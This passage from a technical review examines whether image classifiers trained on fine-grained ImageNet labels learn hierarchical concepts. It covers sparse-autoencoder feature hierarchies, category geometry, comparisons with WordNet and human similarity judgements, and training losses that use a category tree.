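The follow-up also trained autoencoders on a ResNet that had learned only from ImageNet labels, but it reports coverage only for DINOv2. A linear classifier reached 80.1% accuracy on the ResNet's original activity and 78.3% on the autoencoder's features, so the features kept most of the information about leaf classes. Computing coverage for the ResNet features would be an easy and useful next step. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to another classifier trained on ImageNet labels, the network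 in which Alsallakh and colleagues found their vehicle units. It studied how features divide among the network's parallel branches rather than how they relate to a category tree.

### Parent and child features

A feature can cover a WordNet category and still behave inconsistently from one photograph to the next. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features. The examples in this table apply them to dogs:

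| Requirement | What it means for "dog" and "beagle" |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each feature stands for |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Beagle" is more specific than "dog" |
| Sibling similarity | The features under "dog", such as "beagle" and "pug", resemble one another |
| Activation implication | When "beagle" is active, "dog" is active too |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, "dog" is usually at least as strong |
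| Frequent refinement | When "dog" is active, at least one breed usually is as well |
| Conditional correlation | "Dog" gets stronger as the breed features get stronger |

Their measures need no labels. For example, they judge how specific a feature is by computing how similar the photographs that activate it are. They checked this measure on the real ImageNet hierarchy, where the child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of the links.

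Grandien and colleagues then compared six kinds of autoencoder on three models: DINOv2, CLIP (which learned from photographs paired with text) and Gemma-4 (a language model that also accepts images). They linked a parent feature $i$ to a child feature $j$ if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activity:

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\, i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} a_j(x)}{\sum_{x:\, j \text{ active}} a_j(x)} \geq 0.9$$

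where $a_j(x)$ is the activity of feature $j$ on photograph $x$. After removing noisy and redundant links, they got these hierarchies for CLIP, from about 6,140 features in each autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, keeps the 64 largest | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Nested, with several limits on active features | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
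| Nested, with several sizes of feature set | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Separate sparsity penalties for groups of features | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Built-in two-level tree | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, adds features one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard autoencoder already placed about a third of its features in a hierarchy, and its parents and children mostly made sense. The built-in tree forced parents and children to be active together, but the children were typically less specific than their parents or had no clear meaning, so a tree of features is not enough to show a hierarchy of concepts.

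The main problem was absorption, which took two forms. In hard absorption, as in the last row of the beagle example, the parent is inactive when the child is active. In soft absorption, as in the middle row, both are active, but the parent is weaker when the child is stronger. For every kind of autoencoder, the correlation between parents and children was positive on average but negative in many groups. Nested autoencoders reduced hard absorption but not soft absorption.

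The hierarchies probably understate hard absorption. If a "dog" feature doesn't activate for most beagles, it fails the 90% rule, so "beagle" never appears as its child and the absorption isn't counted.

The pattern was similar for all three models, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from how autoencoders are trained. If they are right, failing to find a "dog" feature with an autoencoder is weak evidence that the network lacks one. However, none of the three models learned only from leaf labels, and a model's training affects which groups appear. In CLIP, one parent feature covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, presumably because their captions share the word "pool". A flat classifier never receives the names of its classes, so it could not form a group that way.

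### The geometry proposed for language models

A language model computes the probability of each possible next word much as an image classifier computes the probability of each class. Each word's score is the dot product of the model's internal state and the word's own weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, use this to define a direction for "animal". Adding it to the internal state should make animal words more likely as a group without changing the odds between "dog" and "tiger". Those odds depend on the difference between the two words' scores, so the direction must add the same amount to the score of every animal word. It must also add a single, smaller amount to the score of every other word.

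They prove that a hierarchy then appears as right angles. The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it:

$$\bar{l}_{\text{animal}} \perp \left(\bar{l}_{\text{mammal}} - \bar{l}_{\text{animal}}\right)$$

If "animal" is $(1, 0)$ and "mammal" is $(1, 1)$, the refinement from animal to mammal is $(0, 1)$. Sibling categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews this proposal alongside neural collapse, which also produces a simplex. In neural collapse all the corners are equally far apart, but Park and colleagues' simplex can have any proportions.

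Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in the language model Gemma and report that the vectors fit the theory. In conference slides, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compare the cosines between these vectors with distances in WordNet, using shuffled vectors as a control.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. Class means in an image classifier show how that can happen. Suppose that all class means are equidistant, and define "animal" as the average of the animal means and "mammal" as the average of the mammal means. The refinement is then exactly perpendicular to "animal". With four animals, two of them mammals, and one coordinate per class, the product is

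$$\left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right) \cdot \left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14\right) = 0$$

The result is the same for any subset of any group, including a random one, so right angles between averages are not evidence that a classifier has learned a hierarchy.

The definition also applies to image classifiers, because the formula for the scores is the same. An "animal" direction would add one amount to the score of every animal class and a different amount to the score of every other class. But, as with probes, such a direction exists for every group of classes if the penultimate layer is wide enough and the final weights have no special dependence on one another. The test would be more demanding in a network such as ResNet-18, whose penultimate layer is too narrow to have such a direction for most groups.

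The evidence from language models applies less well to image classifiers than the definition does. Language models are trained on text containing the words "animal" and "mammal", which an ImageNet classifier is never trained on. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical geometry to which words appear together. Photographs would have to supply a similar pattern through shared visible features, and results from language models can't establish that they do.

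### Changing a feature to test its use

The results for GoogLeNet's units, for coverage and for parent and child features are all correlational. They show which photographs a feature responds to. Testing the fourth claim requires an experiment that changes the feature and measures the effect on the network's output.

Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching autoencoder features switched on or off as they should. Larger autoencoders matched human annotations better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes. This experiment tests whether a feature responds to its concept, but doesn't test whether the network relies on that feature.

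Alsallakh and colleagues also removed the colour from photographs and measured GoogLeNet's precision on them. It dropped by 60% for fruits and 67% for dishes, far more than for most other groups. Colour therefore affects the network's decisions about a whole superclass. But one of the units that mark out strawberries responds to red objects in general, so the network can rely on colour without using a feature for "fruit".

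Two recent studies did intervene inside image classifiers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight autoencoder features in an aircraft classifier, one at a time, and separated the effect from errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction. On average, the score of the correct class fell by 0.098 and its lead over the closest other class by 0.113. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. The selected features therefore contributed to the decision, but only slightly, since the smaller lead lowers the odds of the correct class relative to that other class by about 11%, and no prediction changed. The study concludes that the evidence for a class is spread over many features.

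*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked channels, the outputs of individual filters, by how strongly they focused on the tail of one Birman cat. It then used that ranking to remove channels while the network classified other photographs of Birmans. With 70% of the channels removed, the probability of the correct class was 0.61 if the tail-focused channels went first, 0.83 if the order was random and 0.88 if they went last, so these channels matter for recognising Birmans. The experiment did not measure whether other breeds also lost probability, so it does not show whether the network uses these channels for "cat" as a superclass.

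The number of features removed can also change the conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features that a probe and a language model shared. Removing the 96 most important ones reversed 31% of the model's true-or-false answers, but removing all 126 reversed only 10%. An experimenter who removed only the full set would have greatly underestimated the effect.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on a superclass feature in an ImageNet classifier trained only on the most specific labels. The test would need no new training. A researcher could fit a "dog" direction on terriers and hounds, remove it from the network's activations for photographs of other breeds, and measure the total probability of all dog classes. Removing directions fitted to random groups of classes of the same size would provide a baseline. If the network uses a general dog feature, the total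 should fall well below that baseline, while the odds between one breed and another stay roughly the same. Adding the direction to the activations for a photograph of an airliner would be less informative. If the network then classified the photograph as a beagle, this would show only that the final weights respond to the direction, not that the network normally relies on it to recognise dogs.

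## Visual resemblance, WordNet and human concepts

A unit that responds to all 120 breeds of dog might be detecting dogs, or it might be detecting fur, a muzzle and four legs. This distinction matters little for dogs, because few other things have all three features. It matters more for categories whose members look different from one another, and for categories that exclude some lookalikes. When researchers report that a network's classes match a hierarchy, readers need to know whether a hierarchy based on visual similarity would match just as well.

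### Appearance, word meaning and human judgement

We can arrange the same classes by how they look, by where WordNet puts them, or by how similar people judge them to be. A beagle is closer to a tabby than to an airliner in all three arrangements, but whether a dolphin is closer to a shark or a dog depends on which arrangement we use. By appearance, the dolphin belongs with the shark, because both have fins and a streamlined body and usually appear against water. In WordNet, it belongs with the dog, because both are mammals. People might group it with either, depending on whether they have shape or biology in mind.

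A teddy bear looks like a brown bear, and ImageNet has a class for each, but WordNet lists teddy bears as playthings, alongside dolls. WordNet also groups objects that have no obvious visible feature in common, such as mousetraps, hourglasses and electric fans, which all count as "devices". That may be why Alsallakh and colleagues found no clear "device" unit in GoogLeNet.

The choice of hierarchy can change how we judge a single prediction. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph for which a small ResNet, trained on the leaf labels of CIFAR-100, split its probability roughly 60/20/20 between shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 groups sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. The paper's method adds up the probabilities within each category at each level of a tree and measures how much the entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, falls from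 one level to the next one up. A large fall means that most of the network's uncertainty was between members of the same category.

Here the entropy over leaf classes is 0.95. With CIFAR-100's superclasses, it falls by 29% if the shark has the highest probability and by 47% if one of the mammals does. With a tree that has a branch for large sea animals, it falls to zero. Boggust and colleagues report that most of this network's mistakes did not fit CIFAR-100's superclasses, and that it had learned to separate images by visual properties such as colour.

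### WordNet as a standard

WordNet can group things that look nothing alike. *BREEDS* (2020), which builds image tests from ImageNet's classes, gives the example of umbrellas and roofs, which are both "coverings". *Classifying concepts via visual properties* (2021) argues more generally that photographs attached to a hierarchy of words may not contain the information needed to rebuild it. A network that fails to put umbrellas near roofs may therefore have learned everything it could from the images.

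Distances in WordNet are also uneven. *Combinaison d'information visuelle, conceptuelle, et contextuelle pour la construction automatique de hierarchies* (2013) counts 11 nodes on the shortest path from whale to shark and only 7 from whale to human, which is biologically correct but a poor guide to visual resemblance. *Visual Concept Ontology for Image Annotations* (2014) adds that some branches of WordNet are much deeper than others, which makes it hard to quantify how closely two categories are related. Counted the same way, the path from Border terrier to collie has 7 nodes, as many as the path from whale to human, because it goes up through "hunting dog" and down through "working dog".

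Many formulas turn WordNet's links into a similarity score, but the choice between them matters less. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, compared five of them on the classes of CIFAR-100 and found an average rank correlation of 0.89 between the scores. They point out that all five formulas use the same WordNet tree, so the agreement doesn't show that the tree is a good standard.

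ImageNet's uneven choice of classes adds another distortion. According to *BREEDS*, the branch for dogs is 25 times the size of the branch for cats. The 120 dog breeds make up 12% of the 1,000 classes, but 51% of all pairs of animal classes include at least one dog. The breeds form 7,140 pairs among themselves, while the three classes of people form three.

A network that placed the dogs close together and left all other pairs of classes equally far apart would have learned only one narrow category. Its distances would still have a correlation of 0.14 with a simple tree that has one branch for animals, one for artefacts and one for everything else. If the network did the same for the five classes of domestic cat instead, the correlation would be 0.005. A single cophenetic correlation over all pairs therefore depends heavily on how a network places dogs and very little on how it places cats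 or people. Researchers can correct for this by scoring each superclass separately, or by sampling superclasses instead of leaf classes.

### The resemblance objection

A sceptic can accept every correlation with WordNet and still argue that the network has learned nothing about categories, on the grounds that photographs from the same WordNet category often look alike and the network merely preserves those resemblances. The linear model is consistent with this objection, because under flat training its whole hierarchy comes from the inputs.

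One way to test the objection is to remove the part of the match that appearance explains. Let $N$, $W$ and $V$ stand for the distances between classes in the network, in WordNet and in appearance. The partial correlation between network and WordNet is

$$r_{NW \cdot V} = \frac{r_{NW} - r_{NV}\, r_{WV}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{NV}^2)(1 - r_{WV}^2)}}$$

For ResNet-50's penultimate layer, Malashin and colleagues found $r_{NW}$ of about 0.6. If appearance correlated at 0.8 with the network and at 0.7 with WordNet, the partial correlation controlling for appearance would be 0.09. If both correlations were 0.3, it would be 0.56. An $r_{NW}$ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with the network having learned almost nothing beyond appearance, or a great deal.

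It is hard to choose a measure for $V$. Distances between raw pixels are sensitive to small shifts, since moving a photograph by one pixel changes its distance to every other photograph. Brust and Denzler compared five visual measures. Two were differences between pixels, one was an index of structural similarity, one used GIST, a hand-designed summary of a scene's layout, and the last was how often five small ResNets confused each pair of classes. The average rank correlation among the five measures was only 0.17, so a partial correlation could depend heavily on which measure is used.

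Brust and Denzler conclude that WordNet predicts visual similarity, and does so better than a baseline that records only whether two classes are identical. That baseline is weak because identical classes account for only 100 of the 10,000 pairs, so its rank correlation with any complete ranking can't exceed $\sqrt{3 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.17$. They also mention an earlier ImageNet study by Deselaers and Ferrari, which found a positive correlation between WordNet similarity and visual similarity using measures that included GIST. Some of the match therefore exists without any trained network, as the objection requires.

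Networks with random weights provide another baseline. Adam and colleagues found almost no coherent structure in one, although they measured structure by shared dependence on weights rather than by distances. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tests trained networks on *BREEDS*, and their 2024 preprint also includes an untrained network. *BREEDS* sorts ImageNet classes into broad groups and divides each group's classes between a training set and a test set. For a classifier already trained on ImageNet's leaf labels, *BREEDS* is a published version of the held-out class test.

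Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report that the untrained network did by far the worst on all four *BREEDS* tests, so training helps a probe extend a broad category to classes it was not fitted on. Among three Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet labels, the smallest did best and the largest worst. These results lack a control with random groups of the same sizes. They also can't show that the probe learned more than visual resemblance, because *BREEDS* rearranged WordNet by hand to group classes by visual characteristics and removed categories such as "covering".

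The most direct test uses cases where appearance and WordNet disagree. On ImageNet, a researcher could check whether the class mean for the orca lies closer to the great white shark or to the beagle, then count how often the network's distances agree with WordNet across many such triplets. The published cases are single examples. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) lists the nearest neighbours of four classes, both by the similarity of a network's outputs and by WordNet. The two lists were alike for Egyptian cat and very different for mushroom and red wine. For soccer ball, the network's neighbours included the football helmet, which is far away in WordNet. In a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet labels, Muttenthaler and colleagues found lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. In these examples the network's groupings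 follow appearance, but researchers choose examples to make a point, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Comparing networks with people

To find out how people arrange the same images, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a set of judgements that they call Levels. They showed each participant three ImageNet photographs and asked which was the odd one out. The data come from 473 people, each of whom completed 330 trials, and five people saw each triplet. There were three kinds of triplet:

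- Coarse triplets show three different categories.
- Fine triplets show three images from one category.
- Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

The sampling used 717 WordNet superclasses instead of the 1,000 leaf classes, so "dog" counted once. This reduced the chance that a random triplet includes a dog from 32% to 0.4%.

To get a network's answer, the researchers take its activity for each of the three images and compute the dot product for each pair. The pair with the largest product counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. The score is the share of triplets on which the network agrees with the majority of participants. A random guess is right 33.3% of the time. The supplement to the preprint gives these scores, in per cent:

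| Network | What it learned from | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary | Coarse after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 40.1 | 51.3 | 92.2 | 67.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 46.5 | 50.0 | 91.9 | not tested |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet photographs without labels | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 | 65.7 |
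| DINOv2 | More photographs, without labels | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP | Photographs paired with text | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 68.5 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| One person against the majority of the others | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 | |

The most useful comparison is between ViT-B and DINOv1, which have the same design and were trained on the same photographs. DINOv1 was trained without labels, by matching different crops of the same picture. On coarse triplets, DINOv1 covers 67% of the distance from chance to human agreement, and ViT-B covers 10%. So a network can learn much of the human arrangement from the photographs without labels, and training on leaf labels did not improve on this and may have weakened it. However, people had selected ImageNet's photographs by category, so DINOv1 still benefited indirectly from human categories.

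The scores of the label-trained transformers look like the result of partial neural collapse. ViT-L almost always pairs two images from the same category, but it is barely better than chance when all three categories differ. If the class means were equidistant, the network would have no basis for choosing among three classes. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not measure collapse, so this explanation is untested. ResNet-50, also trained on leaf labels, covers 46% of the distance on coarse triplets, so the mismatch depends on the network and its training as well as on the labels.

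Part of the mismatch could also come from the dot product, which favours images with large activity. Suppose a network represents a beagle as (1, 0), a tabby as (1, 0.2) and an airliner as (3, 3). The beagle and the tabby are almost identical, but the largest product is between the tabby and the airliner. The dot product is unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, because the match was still low when Muttenthaler and colleagues used correlations, which ignore the overall size of the activity, on an older collection of human similarity ratings. For objects from varied categories, it was 0.09 for ViT-B and 0.30 for DINOv1.

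These results are compatible with the finding that 89% of ResNet-50's mistakes stay within the same broad group (animals, artefacts or everything else). A coarse triplet might contain a teapot, a canoe and a piano, all of them artefacts, and even people agree on the answer only 62% of the time. The instructions let them decide by meaning or appearance. A network with a low score therefore arranges categories differently from people but could still separate animals from artefacts.

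ImageNet's odd selection of classes may be part of the reason. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four convolutional networks trained on Ecoset, a dataset whose 565 categories were meant to suit human perception better. Training on Ecoset gave a better match to people than training on ImageNet in six of twelve comparisons, although the researchers write that it gave a worse match in most settings. On coarse triplets, Ecoset gave the better match for three of the four networks. Inception-v3, for example, scored 45.9% when trained on Ecoset and 36.1% when trained on ImageNet.

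Researchers disagree about how much the method of training matters. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that no single method brings networks significantly closer to people, but notes that these comparisons didn't establish whether the match was at the coarse or the fine level. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) extracted interpretable dimensions from human judgements and from a network trained to classify photographs. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network showed a "striking visual bias". This finding fits the resemblance objection, and is more direct evidence for it than a simple count of agreements could be.

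### Adding the human arrangement

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to give networks the arrangement they lacked. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about 1,854 objects in an existing collection called THINGS. They fitted a linear transformation that made SigLIP's similarities predict these choices, which raised SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS from 44% to 62%. They used this adjusted network, the teacher, to sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters, and drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained the other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for which pair in each triplet was most alike.

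ViT-B's score on coarse triplets rose from 36% to 68%. This exceeds the 62% that people scored, because a network can predict the majority's choice better than an individual does. The lizards moved closer to other animals and away from the plants. Every network also improved on *BREEDS*, with ViT-B among those that gained most.

Two control experiments help explain the gain. When the researchers used SigLIP as a teacher without first fitting it to human choices, ViT-B still reached 56%. About 63% of its improvement therefore came from copying a network that had learned from photographs and text, and the rest came from the human judgements. In the other, they kept each network's weights fixed and fitted only a linear transformation of its activity to the THINGS choices. This raised SigLIP from 47% to 68% on coarse triplets, but ViT-B only from 36% to 41%.

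A linear transformation could thus recover most of the human arrangement from SigLIP, but not from the leaf-label network. The test isn't conclusive, because the method penalised transformations that departed far from simple rescaling. An earlier study, *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), had more success with classifiers, at least for animals. Clustering animal images by a network's activity mixed primates with four-legged animals, but a transformation learned on other animal images separated them.

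### When appearance is enough

A category based on appearance may still be a good one. Sharks and dolphins look alike partly because both swim, so a network that groups them has found a real similarity. Boggust and colleagues note that the features that separate fish from aquatic mammals, such as gills and blowholes, are unlikely to be visible in CIFAR-100's small images. They suggest that such cases can be a reason to revise the human hierarchy for the task. *BREEDS* did this by regrouping WordNet's categories by appearance.

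This reply works for many categories. Dogs look enough like other dogs, birds like other birds, and wheeled vehicles like other wheeled vehicles that grouping them by appearance gives nearly the same hierarchy as grouping them by meaning. For such categories, all four claims could be true of a network that has learned only what things look like.

The reply doesn't support the claim that a network groups things by biology or purpose when these conflict with appearance. The evidence for that claim is weak, and the failures with devices and lizards count against it. A feature's name therefore needs testing on lookalikes and unusual members of the category. For example, "furry, with a face" would be a more accurate name for a "mammal" feature that is active for teddy bears and inactive for dolphins.

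## What changes when broader labels are added

If training on only the most specific labels already produces a hierarchy of concepts, adding broader labels such as "dog" and "animal" should change a network very little. Researchers can check this by training networks on the same photographs with and without the broader labels. They have to compare the networks' internals, because two networks can be equally accurate on the most specific classes but organise them differently. A difference in accuracy is also hard to interpret, since an extra label can make a network easier to train for reasons unrelated to categories.

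### Dalmatians and dogs

Peterson and colleagues compared versions of Inception-v3 with two sets of labels for ImageNet, the 1,000 leaf labels and 308 everyday categories such as "dog". Two of the networks learned from a single set. Two others started with one set and then continued with both, using a loss that gave each set half the weight. The researchers then tested how well similarities in the penultimate layer predicted people's ratings of how alike 120 images were:

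| Training labels | Share of variation in human ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Leaf labels | 38% |
| Everyday labels | 57% |
| Everyday labels, then both | 41% |
| Leaf labels, then both | 57% |

The last network began as the leaf-label network, and the researchers retrained only its final block of layers. The earlier layers must therefore have contained most of what the network needed to match people better. The network that went from everyday labels to both sets matched people little better than the leaf-label network did. Its dogs still clustered tightly, as they did in the network trained on everyday labels alone, so tight clusters evidently don't guarantee a good match to people.

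The network trained only on everyday labels produced a clear dendrogram with three main branches: dogs, other natural things and artificial things. Like the leaf-label network, it learned from a single set of labels, and none of them was "natural" or "artificial". Flat training can therefore produce a division broader than any of the labels, so one-hot targets alone don't explain why the leaf-label network lacked a clear hierarchy.

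The training recipe may be part of the reason. Peterson and colleagues downloaded the leaf-label network already trained, but trained the everyday-label network themselves from random weights. The paper that introduced Inception-v3 also introduced label smoothing, which removes information about which classes resemble one another. The downloaded network may well have lost some of its hierarchy this way. Peterson and colleagues also mention that another leaf-label network had earlier predicted human ratings about as well as their everyday-label network did, so the 38% is not typical of all leaf-label networks.

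They also tested how the networks would extend a new word. People who hear one Dalmatian called a "dax" often accept a poodle as a dax too, but less often after seeing three Dalmatians. To imitate this, the researchers gave each test image $q$ a probability based on its distance $d$ from the average $c$ of the $n$ examples:

$$g(q, c) = \frac{e^{-n\,d(q,c)}}{\sum_j e^{-n\,d(q_j,c)}}$$

The networks trained with everyday labels extended the word to other breeds more readily than the network trained only on the most specific labels. Like people, they extended it less after three examples than after one.

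The formula itself produces that decrease. If another Dalmatian is at distance 1 from the examples and a poodle is at distance 2, the poodle's probability is 37% of the Dalmatian's after one example and 5% after three, whatever labels the network learned from. Doubling all the distances would lower the 37% to 14% without changing how the classes are arranged. Peterson and colleagues don't mention putting the networks on a common scale, so larger distances overall could partly explain why the leaf-label network generalized less broadly.

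### Ten superclasses of three

In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) made a better-controlled comparison by training the same small convolutional network on the same photographs and changing only the labels. The 30 leaf classes, such as lion and banana, belonged to ten superclasses of three, such as mammal and fruit. The researchers fitted linear probes to the last convolutional layer and calculated a separation score, which is higher when superclasses are far apart relative to the spread within them.

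| Training labels | Superclass probe | Leaf probe | Separation of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 90% | 87% | 1.10 |
| Superclass | 93% | 80% | 1.23 |
| Leaf, then superclass | 94% | 85% | 1.29 |
| Superclass, then leaf | 93% | 86% | 1.20 |

Flat training on leaf labels came within four percentage points of the best superclass accuracy. The separation scores did not differ significantly, although a comparison of only ten superclasses could easily miss a moderate difference. The network in the last row finished its training on leaf labels alone, yet it separated superclasses as well as the network trained only on superclass labels.

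The order and level of the labels had little effect on how well superclasses separated, but they had more effect on which visual features the networks used. The network that learned superclasses first was the most robust to most kinds of distortion in photographs, especially noise and blur. Ahn and colleagues also made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When this network's answer matched one of the two objects, it matched the shape 59% of the time, whereas the networks trained with a single set of labels showed no bias toward shape.

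### Extra losses in AlexNet

Alsallakh and colleagues instead added broader labels through small side branches attached to the convolutional layers of AlexNet. Each branch was trained to sort photographs into groups of classes, with three broad groups at the first layer and more groups at later layers. During training, each branch's errors adjusted the layers below it. The researchers then removed the branches, leaving a network identical in design to the original.

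The network misclassified 34.3% of photographs, down from 42.6%. The correct class was missing from its five highest-ranked classes for 13.0% of photographs, down from 19.6%. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the hierarchy because the final network is no more complex than the original.

They also point out that the branches update the early layers directly, which helps with vanishing gradients. In ordinary training, the error signal starts at the output and passes back through every layer, and it can become very weak before it reaches the first ones. A branch adds another error signal partway through the network. In the informal literature review *Hierarchy in Vision Models*, Stevens (2024) argues that if this explains most of the gain, a ResNet would not benefit, because its shortcut connections already carry the signal back.

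Training the side branches on random groups of the same sizes would test whether the benefit comes from the hierarchy or from the extra training signal. If the error fell just as much, the extra signal would explain the benefit. Alsallakh and colleagues report no such control. Their result shows that side branches made AlexNet much more accurate, but it is weak evidence that flat training had failed to learn the hierarchy.

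### The severity of mistakes

Broader labels might also make a network's mistakes less severe without making them less frequent. Bertinetto and colleagues define the severity of a mistake as the height in the category tree of the lowest common ancestor of the predicted and correct classes. Mistaking a beagle for a basset is therefore less severe than mistaking it for an airliner. Across well-known ImageNet classifiers from successive years, the number of mistakes fell sharply, but their average severity hardly changed.

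Bertinetto and colleagues tried two losses that use the tree. One uses their soft labels, which spread part of the target over related classes. The other splits the cross-entropy along the branches of the tree and multiplies the term for a node at depth $h$ by $e^{-\alpha h}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights for "animal", "dog" and "beagle" at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22, so the loss penalizes mistakes about the broad category most.

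They tested both on 608 ImageNet classes and on 1,010 species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Each network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Loss | ImageNet classes, error | Severity | Species, error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 44.0% | 2.43 |
| Weighted split, weak (α = 0.2 and 0.1) | 32.3% | 6.87 | 44.0% | 2.33 |
| Weighted split, strong (α = 0.5) | 37.2% | 6.58 | 52.1% | 2.16 |
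| Soft labels, weak (β = 30) | 31.7% | 6.98 | 44.0% | 2.35 |
| Soft labels, strong (β = 5 and 10) | 37.3% | 6.62 | 55.5% | 2.10 |

Using a little information from the species tree in training made mistakes about 4% less severe without reducing accuracy. Larger reductions in severity came with many more mistakes, and Bertinetto and colleagues describe an "inherent tension" between making fewer mistakes and making less severe ones.

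*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) disputes that the lower average severity is an improvement. The average covers only mistakes, so a network can lower it by making extra mild ones. If a network that makes 30 mistakes with an average severity of 6 makes ten more with a severity of 1, the average falls to 4.75, although the network has only got worse. Karthik and colleagues plotted the number of mistakes at each level of severity and found that the hierarchical losses had lowered the average mostly by adding mild mistakes.

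The figures for the 608 ImageNet classes are consistent with that. Per 100 photographs, the strong weighted split makes 5.7 more mistakes than ordinary cross-entropy, and the total severity rises from 220 to 245. A network that kept all its old mistakes and added 5.7 new ones with an average severity of 4.4 would have the same totals.

Karthik and colleagues prefer to leave the flat-trained network alone and change only how it picks its answer. For each class $k$, they compute the expected severity of answering $k$, and they choose the class with the lowest value:

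$$R(k) = \sum_j C_{kj}\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the network's probability for class $j$, and $C_{kj}$ is the height of the lowest common ancestor of $k$ and $j$. Suppose a network gives "airliner" 0.40, "beagle" 0.35 and "tabby" 0.25, and the lowest common ancestor is at height 1 for the two animals and at height 2 for either animal and the airliner. The expected severity is 1.20 for "airliner", 1.05 for "beagle" and 1.15 for "tabby", so the answer changes from "airliner" to "beagle". The answer provably never changes when one class has a probability above 0.5. The method lowers accuracy very slightly and brings the network's top few guesses much closer to the correct class in the tree.

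Better second guesses are poor evidence that the flat network learned the hierarchy, because the formula itself contains the tree. When the network is confident in its first guess, its probabilities for the other classes have little effect on their ranking. For example, if "beagle" has a probability of 0.90, "airliner" 0.09 and "tabby" 0.01, the formula still ranks "tabby" second, because its expected severity is 1.08, against 1.82 for "airliner".

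Later work suggests that the trade-off between severity and accuracy can be avoided. On CIFAR-100, *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports lower severity than any other method it tests, with about as many mistakes as ordinary cross-entropy. On the ImageNet classes, several rival methods would rank above the paper's method on average severity alone, but they made far more mistakes at every height, including severe ones.

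Bertinetto and colleagues also trained networks on a shuffled version of the species tree. These networks' mistakes, measured by the shuffled tree, were much more severe than those of networks trained and evaluated on the real tree. It is apparently much easier for a loss to encourage groupings that the photographs support than to impose arbitrary ones. This fits the view that the hierarchy in a classifier comes mainly from visual resemblance.

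### Whether hierarchical losses add anything

Stevens concludes from the literature that vision models learn hierarchical structure naturally and that hierarchical objectives never outperform ordinary ones. The first conclusion seems to explain the second, since a hierarchical objective adds nothing if the network already learns the hierarchy without it.

However, his own review includes a counterexample. A method that arranges photographs according to the distances between their labels in a tree reached 79.1% on ImageNet, compared with 77.6% for cross-entropy. It also replaced cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which compares photographs with one another, so the tree may not explain the improvement. Even if hierarchical losses never raised leaf accuracy, that could be because the network already had the hierarchy or because the hierarchy doesn't help tell a beagle from a basset, and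 accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

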